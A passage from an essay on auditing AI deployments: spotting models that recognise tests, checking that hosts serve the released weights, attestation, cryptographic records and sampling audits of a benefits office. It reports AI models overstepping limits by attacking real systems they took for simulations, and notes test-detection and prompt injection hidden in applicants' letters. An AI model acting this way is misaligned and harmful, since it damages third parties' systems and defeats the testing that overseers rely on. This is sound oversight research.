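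Anthropic first explained the incidents mainly as operational failures in which the models mistook real systems for simulated ones. It now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well. The rerun experiments support this revision because better evidence changed Mythos 5's statements much more than its actions. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise.

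The incidents also show how much testing can miss. Anthropic had full access to the models but found no sign of misbehavior this severe in its checks before release. When it later recreated the scenario involving Mythos 5, that model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. This time they were right, so Anthropic is unsure what they would do in a real system.

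Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which Britain's AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorized actions there too. Testers who give a private copy working tools need to isolate it and cannot count on the model to notice if the isolation fails.

### The comparison with test voting

Rivest's objection to test votes, that malicious software might detect the test and behave well, also applies to AI models. If a model can recognize a test, good results are weak evidence about how it behaves at other times, however many tests people run.

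A rigged voting machine can detect a test only if someone writes code to do it, but a language model can learn to recognize tests during ordinary training without anyone intending it. The rigged machine behaves better when tested, so testing can only make it look more honest than it is. A model that detects signs of a test may behave better because those signs suggest it is being watched, or worse because they suggest its actions have no real consequences.

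In some deployments an AI model is easier to test than a voting machine. A voting machine's clock and touchscreen can provide clues that it is being tested, but the benefits office's model receives only text. If testers gave a private copy the exact text of real claims, including the office's system prompt and the wage database's replies, the model could not distinguish the test from ordinary work. Reproducing real inputs is harder for agents and chatbots, because their earlier actions and replies affect the inputs they receive next. The office would also have to give testers its prompt and claim files.

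## Checking that a running service matches the released files

The benefits office's hosting company says it runs the published weights. The office sends it a claim and gets back a decision, an amount and perhaps a line naming the model. The host's own software writes that line, so it would read the same if the host had loaded something else. The host might have a reason to substitute another model or version, since a smaller model or lower-precision weights would cut its costs. It could also run the published weights for nine claims in ten and a cheaper model for the rest.

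A customer can compare the service's answers with those of a private copy of the released model, or ask the host for hardware-based or cryptographic evidence that the service runs the released files. Customers can't open up the host's servers the way GAO staff opened up Sarasota's voting machines.

### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

A single answer is weak evidence of whether a service is running the released weights, because two copies of the same weights often answer differently. How often each answer appears is more informative. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the check as the standard statistical problem of deciding whether two samples came from the same source.

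The auditor chooses 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a scrap of text from Wikipedia. The service answers each prompt ten times, and so does a trusted copy on the auditor's own machine. The auditor then pairs up answers to the same prompt and counts the positions, out of 50, where both have the same token. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match in 20 positions on average, and two answers from the service also match in 20, but an answer from each matches in only 14. The test statistic is

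20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12.

If the same weights and settings had produced all the answers, the three averages would be about equal and the statistic would be close to zero.

To find out how large the statistic can get by luck, the auditor pools the two sets of answers, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the statistic, repeating this many times. Because the splits are random, any difference between the new groups is due to luck. If the auditor flags a service only when its statistic is larger than 95% of those from the random splits, a service that matches the released files has at most a 5% chance of being flagged.

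In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested whether 31 services from nine companies matched the weights Meta had released for four Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. They accepted the weights at either of two common levels of precision, so a service failed only if it differed from both. Eleven failed, including all of Perplexity's, while every service from Microsoft's Azure passed. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model.

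Those results are more than two years old. A failure also did not show whether the company had compressed the weights, trained them further, mishandled a setting or done something else. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect answers.

More recent evidence comes from unofficial resellers, which sell access to well-known models where the developers do not. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that 187 research papers had used 17 such resellers, and audited three of the resellers. Of the 24 model services checked, 11 failed a test that identifies models by their style of answering. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through each reseller. Most of these models are closed, so the resellers' versions could be compared only with the developer's own service. The paper does not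 claim that the resellers meant to deceive, and a style match cannot prove which model is behind a service. But researchers who published results from one of these services may have described the wrong model.

### Why honest services also differ

A host that runs the published weights in good faith will still not reproduce a private copy's answers exactly. One cause is rounding, which makes totals depend slightly on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that servers process requests in batches whose size varies with demand (quoted in Willison, 2025). Batch size affects the order of the additions, so an applicant's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Many engineers blamed the way chips do many sums at once, but the paper points out that a chip repeating one large multiplication gets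 an identical result every time.

Hosts can remove this effect. According to a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different answers on the standard version of vLLM. After the lab rewrote the main operations so that batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 answers were the same, but the rewritten version was slower.

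Compression is another cause, since hosts often store each weight in eight or four bits instead of sixteen, which slightly alters the calculation. Some developers release their weights in compressed form, so serving a compressed model is not necessarily cheating, but a customer who was promised the full version and gets a compressed one has not received what was promised.

The largest differences that arise without any intent to deceive come from the software that runs the model. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same weights on the same hardware with five popular programs and a reference program, always picking the most likely token to remove chance. One small reasoning model got 78.47% of a set of school math problems right with the reference program and 61.87% with a program called Ollama. Two hidden defaults caused most of the gap. Ollama penalized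 the model for repeating words, which makes it harder to work through a sum, and switching off the penalty raised the score by 11.67 points. Ollama also added an extra marker at the start of the text, even when told to leave the prompt unchanged, and removing the marker raised the score by 7.35 points.

Pape and colleagues also found that the choice of program changed, by up to 8.9 percentage points, how often prompts designed to defeat this model's safety training succeeded. The results of a safety test on a private copy may therefore not hold for a host that runs the same weights with different software.

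### Tests that allow for honest differences

The auditor has to allow harmless variation but still catch a swapped model. Zhu and colleagues found a service that appeared to be serving the correct model but left out the space at the start of every answer. This shifted every character by one place, and Gao and colleagues' test flagged the service each time. Once the space was restored, the service usually passed.

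In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send the service 100 prompts taken from real conversations, once each, and have the trusted copy answer each prompt 100 times. A program scores every answer by how far down the model's list of likely tokens its words appear, instead of comparing text position by position. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking of the copy's 100 answers. If its answers gather at one end, the service differs from the copy in some way. The prompts look like normal traffic, so a dishonest host would find it harder to recognize the audit and switch to the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues have not tried the test against a host that knows how it works.

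A newer test is aimed at hosts that swap models only occasionally. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, start from the observation that an honest setting shifts all of a service's answers together, whereas a swapped model produces a few answers that stay odd. They measure how surprising each answer is to the claimed model by adding up −log(probability) for its tokens, and convert this to a score:

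z = (surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

The expected surprise depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. The auditor doesn't know the host's temperature, so a program finds the temperature that brings the average score closest to zero. It then counts the odd answers, which are those that still score above 3. To set the limit on odd answers, the auditor runs the same procedure on a private copy under 16 to 19 honest configurations. The limit was between five and eight in 200.

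On 26 honest services, this test raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. With the same tolerance for honest settings, neither of the two earlier tests could detect a service that swapped one short answer in ten. Mei and colleagues adapted those earlier tests themselves and work for the company that developed the new one, so an independent comparison would be useful.

One supposed false alarm is useful. A service that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, even though it was running the right weights. The benefits office would want to know that its host was adding instructions.

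The cheapest method identifies a model by its answers to requests for a random choice, because models are bad at being random. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, one Qwen model answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 most often answered 47 and Llama 3.3 most often answered 53. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models ten such questions in four languages, for a total of $34.44, and used each model's pattern of one-word answers as a fingerprint.

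| Test | Answers needed from the service | What it detects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 250 | Compressed or watermarked copies, 77% of the time in the median case | Repeated prompts are easy to recognize, and harmless formatting can trigger it |
| Zhu and colleagues | 100 | Four-bit copies, 39% to 64% of the time, averaged over swaps of none to all of the answers | Misses most eight-bit copies |
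| Mei and colleagues | 200 | One swapped answer in ten, at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials | Almost never caught one version of the model's previous release in long answers; four-bit weights pass on short ones |
| Bruckner | 240 | A different model, about 90% of the time | Wrongly rejects about 10% of genuine services |

If most hosts are honest, the error rate in the last row can make most flags false. Suppose that 50 services in 1,000 have swapped their model. Bruckner's test would catch about 45 of them, but it would also flag about 90 of the 950 honest ones, so two flags in three would be false. A flag is therefore a good reason to examine a service more closely, but weak grounds for accusing it. Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of companies offering the same model. In ten pairs, the companies' answers were as far apart as those of some different models, but Bruckner notes that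 updated weights or permitted compression could explain this.

Publishing the weights makes most of these tests much stronger. The auditor can run a reference copy independently, choose its settings and read its exact probabilities, which are needed to compute Mei and colleagues' scores. Even if the service passes, the result applies only to the days on which the auditor sampled it.

### Attestation by secure hardware

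A cooperative host can offer better evidence. Some processors and AI chips can issue an attestation, which is a signed statement of the software they are running. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip. As the machine starts, the chip computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it loads, and that software can then check the fingerprint of the weights. The customer sends a new random number, and the chip signs it together with the software's fingerprint, so the host can't reuse an old statement. The customer then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the fingerprint against one computed from the published files. The signed statement also has to include the key that encrypts the connection. Otherwise, the host could show one machine's attestation and answer from another machine.

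Publishing the files helps with this check too, because customers of a closed model would receive a fingerprint but have nothing of their own to compare it with.

Attestation slows a service only slightly. When the company Phala Network tested NVIDIA's H100 chips in 2024, the secure mode slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7%, and barely slowed large models. But the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and trust that its keys are secret and that the attested software has no security holes.

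The customer also has to trust anyone with physical access to the server. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company described an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost under $1,000, they read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, extracted signing keys from current Intel and AMD systems, and could then forge attestations. The attack requires physical access, which a hosting company has. Attestation is therefore good evidence that a remote intruder or careless employee hasn't altered the service, but weaker evidence if the host is determined to cheat.

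### Cryptographic proofs of an answer

A proof of inference works without trusted hardware. The host first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that ties the host to one exact set of numbers. With each answer, it supplies a mathematical proof that running those weights on the customer's input gives that answer. Checking the proof takes seconds and does not require the weights. The customer needs to trust only the cryptography and the program that checks the proof.

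Producing the proofs takes a lot of computing. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image model. By 2024, zkLLM, a system by Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang, needed under 15 minutes for a language model with 13 billion weights. At 15 minutes each, proving the office's 100,000 monthly decisions would take 25,000 hours, or about 34 machines running all month. Kimi K3 uses eight times as many weights for each token, so if the time grew in proportion, the office would need about 270 machines.

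The office could avoid most of this computing time by having the host commit to all its answers first and then prove only a few hundred that an auditor picks at random. Proving the answers to 300 claims with the smaller model would take 75 hours on one machine. This check would almost certainly catch a host that had swapped one answer in ten.

Open-weight models allow an even simpler check. If the host records each input and the random numbers it used to choose tokens, an auditor can run the input through the published weights and see whether the answer matches, allowing for rounding. This takes about as much computation as producing the answer did. Proofs are more useful when the weights are secret or the checker isn't allowed to see the input. Related proofs can show that a decision followed a rule an agency had committed to.

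### When behavior changes but the weights do not

A service's behavior can change even if its weights pass all of these checks. *The name is not the model*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, sent the same 100 harmful requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model, through Google and through the routing service OpenRouter. A panel of eleven AI graders judged 57% of the OpenRouter answers harmful, compared with 12% of the Google answers.

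The author then used OpenRouter to compare two routes that reported the same model version, down to the date, and a large gap remained. On one route, the compliance rate also fell from 57% to 19% within twelve days, while the version label stayed the same. This small experiment by one person can't show whether the weights differed. The pattern of refusals suggested that the instructions differed instead. If so, both routes would have passed even a perfect check of the weights.

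Faults in a company's own systems can have similar effects. In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three bugs that had made Claude's answers worse over the previous weeks. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic. During that period, about 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the third could make the software discard the most likely token. Anthropic's own evaluations had not detected the decline that users were reporting.

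Changing a few lines of a chatbot's instructions can do more damage than any of these bugs. On May 14, 2025, someone at xAI made an unauthorized change to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that answers posts on X. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts. In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. The company said the cause was not the underlying model but an update, live for 16 hours, to code that fed instructions to the bot.

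Publishing the prompts after the first incident was worthwhile because it lets people look for troubling instructions. But it has the same limitation as publishing weights, in that readers cannot tell from the file which instructions the service is using at a given moment.

### X's recommendation code

X had already tried to earn trust by publishing code. On March 31, 2023, when it was still called Twitter, it released much of the code that chooses posts for its "For You" feed. The release explained the general method. For each user, the system gathers about 1,500 candidate posts, and a neural network estimates the chance that the user will like each one, reply to it, report it and so on. The system multiplies each chance by a fixed number and adds up the results:

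score = 0.5 × P(like) + 13.5 × P(reply) − 369 × P(report) + …

Outsiders learned from this that the company counted a likely reply 27 times as much as a likely like, which shows something about what it wanted to promote.

Outsiders could not reproduce anyone's feed, however, because the company had not released the network's trained weights, its training data or the records of users' activity that it takes as input. A researcher who suspected that the feed favored one party could read the formula but could not test which of two posts ranked higher. No one could confirm that the site was running the published version, either. X released the code of a successor system in January 2026, and the first version left out even the fixed numbers in the formula. To find out what the feed promotes, researchers still have to record what it shows people.

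### The right version can be wrong

The benefits office's host could run published weights on attested hardware, include the system prompt and settings in the fingerprint, and pass every statistical test. An auditor would then have strong evidence that the running service matched the one the office had approved.

But the approved version may itself contain the error, as Rivest pointed out about voting machines. If the office approved a prompt containing last year's income limit, the attestation would only confirm that the service was using that exact prompt.

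## Records of AI outcomes that do not depend on the AI

If the approved software can contain errors, people need a way to find wrong decisions without trusting it. Rivest defined software independence for voting systems. Under a version adapted for AI, a deployment is software-independent if an undetected error in its model or code (including the system prompt, filters and tools) cannot cause an undetectable error in the outcome.

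### Replacing the benefits office's software

In Rivest's thought experiment, an adversary can secretly replace any of the software. Suppose the adversary gives the benefits office a model that refuses 300 valid claims a month, and the office keeps only the model's decisions and written explanations. One applicant's payslip shows a monthly income of $1,290, but the explanation lists it as $1,920, which is over the $1,800 limit. Anyone who reads the explanation will think the refusal was correct, so the office fails the test.

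If the office also keeps the payslips, a reviewer can open the file and see the error. But the adversary can also replace the software that receives claims. The new version could save a summary instead of the payslip, or leave some claims off the list. Rivest describes a similar weakness in electronic poll books, which check voters in at the polling place. If a poll book keeps no paper record for each voter, officials have to trust its software to show that the number of ballots matches the number of voters. Rivest therefore considers it software-dependent, even if the ballots are on paper. The office likewise needs a count of claims that doesn't come from its own software.

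Appeals would reveal some wrong refusals, because refused applicants have a reason to complain and can bring their payslips. People who are paid more than they are owed have no reason to complain, so an office that relied on appeals could overpay for years without finding out.

Once someone finds that a claim was wrongly refused, the office can decide it again from the documents and pay what it owes. This resembles Rivest's strong form of software independence, in which officials can correct a wrong outcome as well as detect it. When a driverless car injures someone, records can reveal the error, but nobody can undo the injury.

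### What the outcome record needs

An outcome record must be complete, because the missing cases may be the ones decided wrongly. If the office left its 2,000 wrong decisions off the list, an audit of the other 98,000 would find no errors. To find missing cases, auditors can compare the list with the bank's record of payments and the mail room's count of applications. The office can also give each applicant a numbered receipt to check against the list.

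A record can be authentic but incomplete. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) describe a company that computed fingerprints of the content at public web addresses. In 74 cases the software stopped reading at exactly its size limit, so the fingerprint was correct but may have covered only the first part of the content. They recommend that every important record state whether the observation finished, which population it came from and what it left out.

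As in an election audit, the office must finalize the record before anyone draws the sample. Someone else, such as a court or a public auditor, must also hold a copy. Otherwise the office could delete a file, even if it couldn't alter one unnoticed.

Each decision must be linked to evidence that the AI did not create, such as payslips, a lease or a statement from the employer. The wage database is a poor source for this check, even though it is not an AI system, because the model relied on it. If the database wrongly listed an applicant's income as zero, auditors who consulted it would repeat the mistake.

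Finally, people must be able to read the evidence without the office's software. Auditors who rely on the office's own AI to read scanned payslips would still be trusting the system they are supposed to check.

An election's paper trail meets most of these requirements. The office has to gather its evidence from several places, and some uses of AI, such as open-ended conversation, may have no correct outcome to record.

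### Fixing records without publishing them

The office cannot publish its files because they contain people's incomes and addresses. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) explains how an agency can use a cryptographic commitment, "the digital equivalent of a sealed document", to fix the contents of a record while keeping them secret.

In a common version, a computer calculates a fingerprint of the file combined with a secret random number, called the opening key. The office publishes the fingerprint as its commitment. Later it gives an auditor the file and the key, and the auditor repeats the calculation. If the results match, the office had that exact file when it published the commitment.

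The random number keeps short records secret. If the office published a fingerprint of "claim 4071: refused" made without the random number, a neighbor could calculate the fingerprints of "claim 4071: refused" and "claim 4071: paid" and see which one matched.

Kroll and colleagues suggest publishing commitments in a newspaper or the *Federal Register*, which establishes a reliable date. The office can print a single value to cover all 100,000 commitments. To produce it, the office computes a fingerprint of each pair of commitments, then repeats the process with the results until one value remains. This takes 17 rounds, since 2^17 is 131,072. Changing any record would change the final value, and an applicant needs only about 17 other fingerprints to confirm that a record is included.

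A commitment does not make a record true. If the office enters a false income before committing, the commitment only fixes the false income. Kroll and colleagues also point out that an agency could commit to nonsense or destroy the opening key. Observers would know the agency had misbehaved, but not what it was hiding. An oversight body could penalize the agency and assume the worst about the missing file.

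Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a decision process is fair. It is often unnecessary because an agency can commit to a secret rule and then prove that it applied this rule in every case. This helps when disclosure would do harm. If a tax agency published its rule for choosing whom to audit, tax cheats could adjust their returns to avoid selection. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for such proofs. It lets a company show that an approved model produced a given result from approved data without revealing the model or the data. The proof covers only the calculation, so auditors must still judge whether the data were accurate and the rule was lawful.

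Disclosure is insufficient partly because even experts struggle to predict what code will do, and with machine learning the code does not contain the rule the system learned. Releasing the weights partly answers this objection, but people still cannot tell whether an agency used the disclosed rule in their own case. In Kroll's example of a computerized lottery, an expert can confirm that the published program picks winners at random, but rerunning it will probably produce different winners, so no one can tell from the code whether the program picked the announced winners.

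### A proof that anyone can check

In some fields, people can check an AI's result without knowing anything about the AI. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he had found with Claude, has 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean's users certified it the next day without examining Claude's weights or reasoning.

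The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains the certification, which followed four questions from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a Lean blog post. The first question is whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis came from Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, where experts had already examined it carefully.

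Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Two independent programs then confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly the one stated in Mathlib. Finally, several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. The checkers read an exported file that could not run any code, so nothing malicious in the original could interfere.

The certification therefore depends on the checkers but not on Claude. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models helped people find a spate of bugs in Lean's checkers that year. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner had not seen one do this without being asked. Using several checkers helps because they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with a mathematical proof, relative to set theory,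 that it cannot accept a false proof.

Two of the outside mathematicians who checked the proof ran their checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company whose model found the proof. The verdicts came from the proof-checking programs, not from Claude. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides the exported proof, its fingerprint and the necessary commands, so anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat the checks without Claude. The fastest check took less than four minutes.

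Mathematicians knew the proof was correct before they could explain it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page draft guide written with the help of three AI systems, still relies on thirteen hypotheses it does not prove.

Few AI outcomes are as easy to check as a formal proof, which, unlike a decision on a benefits claim, contains all the evidence for its conclusion. Even in mathematics, someone has to confirm that the checked statement is the one people care about. Xena reports that OpenAI published Lean code with about 290 mathematical results in October 2026, and that in about 38 cases the code did not state the main theorem of the corresponding paper.

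### Crashes that other people record

A serious crash involving a driverless car usually leaves records outside the car's software, such as police reports, insurance claims and hospital records. Investigators can count such crashes without knowing how the software works.

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, compiles its own safety figures. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the full distance, that is about 180 injury crashes, compared with an estimated 1,020 for human drivers.

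Waymo takes its crash counts from reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator. The human crash rate comes from police records, which Waymo adjusts upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

The figures are only partly independent of Waymo, which writes the crash reports and supplies the mileage. To conceal an injury rate as high as human drivers', Waymo would have had to omit about 840 crashes, each involving at least one injured person who could expose the omission. Omitting five crashes would be much easier. Waymo publishes the identification numbers of the reports it uses, so researchers can look up the reports, and it classifies an injury as serious only if the police did.

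Outsiders have less evidence for checking Waymo's mileage. If the company overstated it by 10%, every crash rate would appear about 9% lower than it was.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by insurers, published its own study in July. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people typically report to the police. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), injury crashes were 81% lower, and the reduction in all reportable crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than human drivers', but the sample was small. IIHS's injury figure is very close to Waymo's. This only partly confirms Waymo's figure, because IIHS also used mileage data from Waymo.

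The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes two other limitations of the IIHS study. Waymo did not use freeways during the study period, although 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. Its cars also often drive empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. IIHS wants a national reporting system for automated vehicles' crashes and mileage, which could make the mileage easier to check.

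### The Post Office's own accounts

The British Post Office relied on a computer system's own records, with terrible results. From 1999, its branches kept their accounts on Horizon, software supplied by Fujitsu. If a branch had less cash than Horizon said it should, the Post Office held the branch manager responsible. Over the next sixteen years, prosecutors used Horizon's figures to bring cases against more than 900 people, and the Post Office itself brought most of those cases.

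Counting the cash in the safe could not protect a manager, because Horizon calculated how much should have been there. In 2015, for example, a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, received £8,000 in cash and Horizon recorded it four times, creating a false shortfall of £24,000. A signed receipt for the £8,000 would have shown that the other three entries were wrong.

Fujitsu's staff could also change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not. Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence.

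In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in which the prosecution had depended on Horizon's reliability and had no independent evidence that any money was missing. It upheld three others because Horizon's reliability had not been essential to those cases. Publishing the source code might have helped the defendants' experts find bugs much earlier, but it could not have shown whether a particular branch had lost money.

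### Why an AI's logs are not independent evidence

An AI system's logs can mislead people in the same way. Kroll and colleagues note that logs are ordinary computer files, which someone can rewrite to describe events that never happened. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by who could falsify it:

| Evidence | Who could still falsify it unnoticed |
|---|---|
| The AI agent's own account of what it did | The agent, its provider or its host |
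| Logs that the provider controls | The provider or its host |
| Records committed to an outside witness | Anyone who can enter false information before the commitment |
| Records produced inside attested hardware | Someone who can defeat the hardware's security |

A log of a model's reasoning may be false even if nobody has tampered with it. The model writes its reasoning in the same way as its decisions, so if it wrongly refuses a request because it misread $1,290 as $1,920, its explanation will contain the same error. An unaltered log of Claude Mythos 5's break-ins would likewise include its mistaken claim that the real systems were simulated. A model may also leave out something that influenced its decision.

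Records of an AI's actions are better evidence when someone other than the AI keeps them. If an agent reports that it has paid an applicant, the applicant's bank can confirm whether the money arrived. Once other evidence has revealed an error, investigators can still use the agent's own log to work out how it happened.

### A second AI as judge

Checking payslips takes people a long time, so the office might ask a second AI to review every decision. How much this helps depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose each would get a share p of claims wrong. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, the chance that both are wrong about the same claim is

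p² + ρp(1 − p),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always fail together. Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. The correction for repeated tests of the same claim file applies here too, so n judges are worth only n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. The table applies both formulas to the office's 100,000 monthly claims, with p at 2%.

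| Correlation between errors | Claims that both models get wrong | Independent opinions from nine judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 530 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1,020 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1 |

Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent votes. By this formula, the correlation between the judges was about 0.44.

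Some of the correlation comes from shared parts. If an applicant hides an instruction in a letter and it fools the office's model, it will probably also fool a judge built on the same model. Choosing a judge from a different developer reduces this risk, but some claims are hard for any model. People's errors are also correlated. In an experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander describe, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification, and the versions failed together far more often than chance would predict.

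Two models with unrelated weaknesses can both be wrong if they rely on the same faulty wage database. The judge needs to see the payslip to notice the error.

A second AI is most useful for choosing which files people should examine. If the correlation is 0.5 and every decision is either to pay or to refuse, the two models will disagree on about 1,960 claims. By checking those files against the payslips, people would find about 980 of the office's 2,000 wrong decisions. An error confirmed by the payslips is real even if the second AI is unreliable.

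The judge's approval of the other files is much weaker evidence than a proof checker's approval. A proof checker can settle a question because it follows exact rules, and in con-leche's case because someone has proved that it cannot accept a false proof. Nobody has proved anything similar about a language model's judgment of a benefits claim. The other 1,020 wrong decisions are among the files on which the two models agree, so people have to check some of those files as well.

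## Sampling AI decisions to test a claimed error rate

The benefits office says at most 2% of its 100,000 monthly decisions are wrong. Suppose it has kept a complete record for March, including the original documents, and a court holds a copy that the office cannot change. Auditors can then test the claim by examining randomly drawn decisions until the evidence is strong enough, much as election officials test a reported result.

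### The audit step by step

The auditors set a risk limit of 5% and draw decisions at random from the court's list. For each one, a reviewer who has not seen the AI's answer reads the payslips, the lease and the rules and decides the claim. If the two decisions differ, the auditors count the AI's as wrong. They also count a decision as wrong if its file is missing, since the office could otherwise hide errors by discarding files.

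As in the election audit, a statistic T starts at 1. The election factors came from the reported vote shares, but the office has promised only a maximum, so the auditors have to guess what error rate it really achieved. Suppose they guess 1%. The chance of drawing a correct decision is 0.99 if the rate is 1% and 0.98 if it is 2%, so they multiply T by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.0102, for each correct decision. For each wrong one they multiply it by 0.01/0.02, or 0.5. After c correct decisions and w wrong ones,

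T = (0.99/0.98)^c × 0.5^w.

The auditors confirm the claim when T reaches 20. If exactly 2% of decisions are wrong, the average factor is

0.98 × (0.99/0.98) + 0.02 × 0.5 = 1,

which makes this the same fair game as in a tied election, with at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If more than 2% are wrong, the chance is lower still.

The auditors can stop when the natural logarithm of T reaches 3.00. Each correct decision adds 0.01015 to it, so 296 correct decisions in a row are enough. A wrong decision halves T, and the auditors need about 68 more correct ones to make up for it. They can stop after 365 decisions if one is wrong, and after 642 if five are wrong.

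If the true error rate is 1%, the average gain per decision is

0.99 × 0.01015 − 0.01 × 0.6931 ≈ 0.0031,

and the audit takes about 960 decisions on average. About one such audit in twenty would meet no errors and stop at 296, while others would run past 2,000. If a review takes half an hour, 960 reviews are about twelve weeks' work for one person.

The sequential audit needs about twice as many correct decisions as the 150 required by the 3/n rule for clean tests, because it allows some wrong ones. Auditors could use the smaller number if they fixed the sample at 150 and failed the office for a single error, but an office with a 1% error rate would pass that test less than a quarter of the time.

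### Error rates close to the limit

An office whose error rate is just under 2% has kept its promise, but auditors will struggle to confirm this. The table gives the average number of reviews, first with the factors above and then with factors that happen to match the true rate.

| True error rate | Reviews with factors set for 1% | Reviews with factors set for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 450 | about 370 |
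| 1% | about 960 | about 960 |
| 1.4% | about 9,800 | about 2,900 |
| 1.5% | about 34,000 | about 4,300 |
| 1.8% | probably all 100,000 | about 28,000 |

If the auditors set the factors for a 1% error rate, T tends to shrink once the true rate passes about 1.44%. At a true rate of 1.5%, T would still reach 20 in about 70% of audits through a lucky run of correct decisions, usually within 10,000 reviews, but the remaining audits would go through all 100,000 files. The auditors don't know the true rate, but they can re-estimate it from the decisions already reviewed, as Stark's ALPHA method does for elections. The risk limit still holds if they set each factor before drawing the next decision.

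Reviewing all 100,000 claims at half an hour each would take about 25 person-years, so the auditors could not realistically fall back on a full count, as an election audit can. In practice they would set a limit of perhaps 3,000 reviews and, if T had not reached 20 by then, report that they could not confirm the claimed error rate.

That verdict does not mean the claim is false. To show that it is false, the auditors can track a second statistic on the same sample, multiplying it by 0.97/0.98 for each correct decision and by 1.5 for each wrong one. If the office has kept its promise, this statistic also has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20. If the true error rate is 3%, the statistic reaches 20 after about 1,350 reviews on average.

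### When the reviewers make mistakes

Deciding a benefits claim takes more judgment than reading a ballot, which people can usually do at a glance. Suppose the office's true error rate is 1% and reviewers misjudge 1% of both correct and incorrect decisions. In 10,000 decisions, they would recognize 99 of the 100 wrong ones and wrongly flag 99 of the 9,900 correct ones. The measured error rate would be 1.98%, so close to the 2% limit that the auditors would probably fail to confirm a true claim. Half the errors they reported would be correct decisions that reviewers had misjudged. If reviewers wrongly flagged 2% of correct decisions, even a perfect system would appear to have a 2% error rate.

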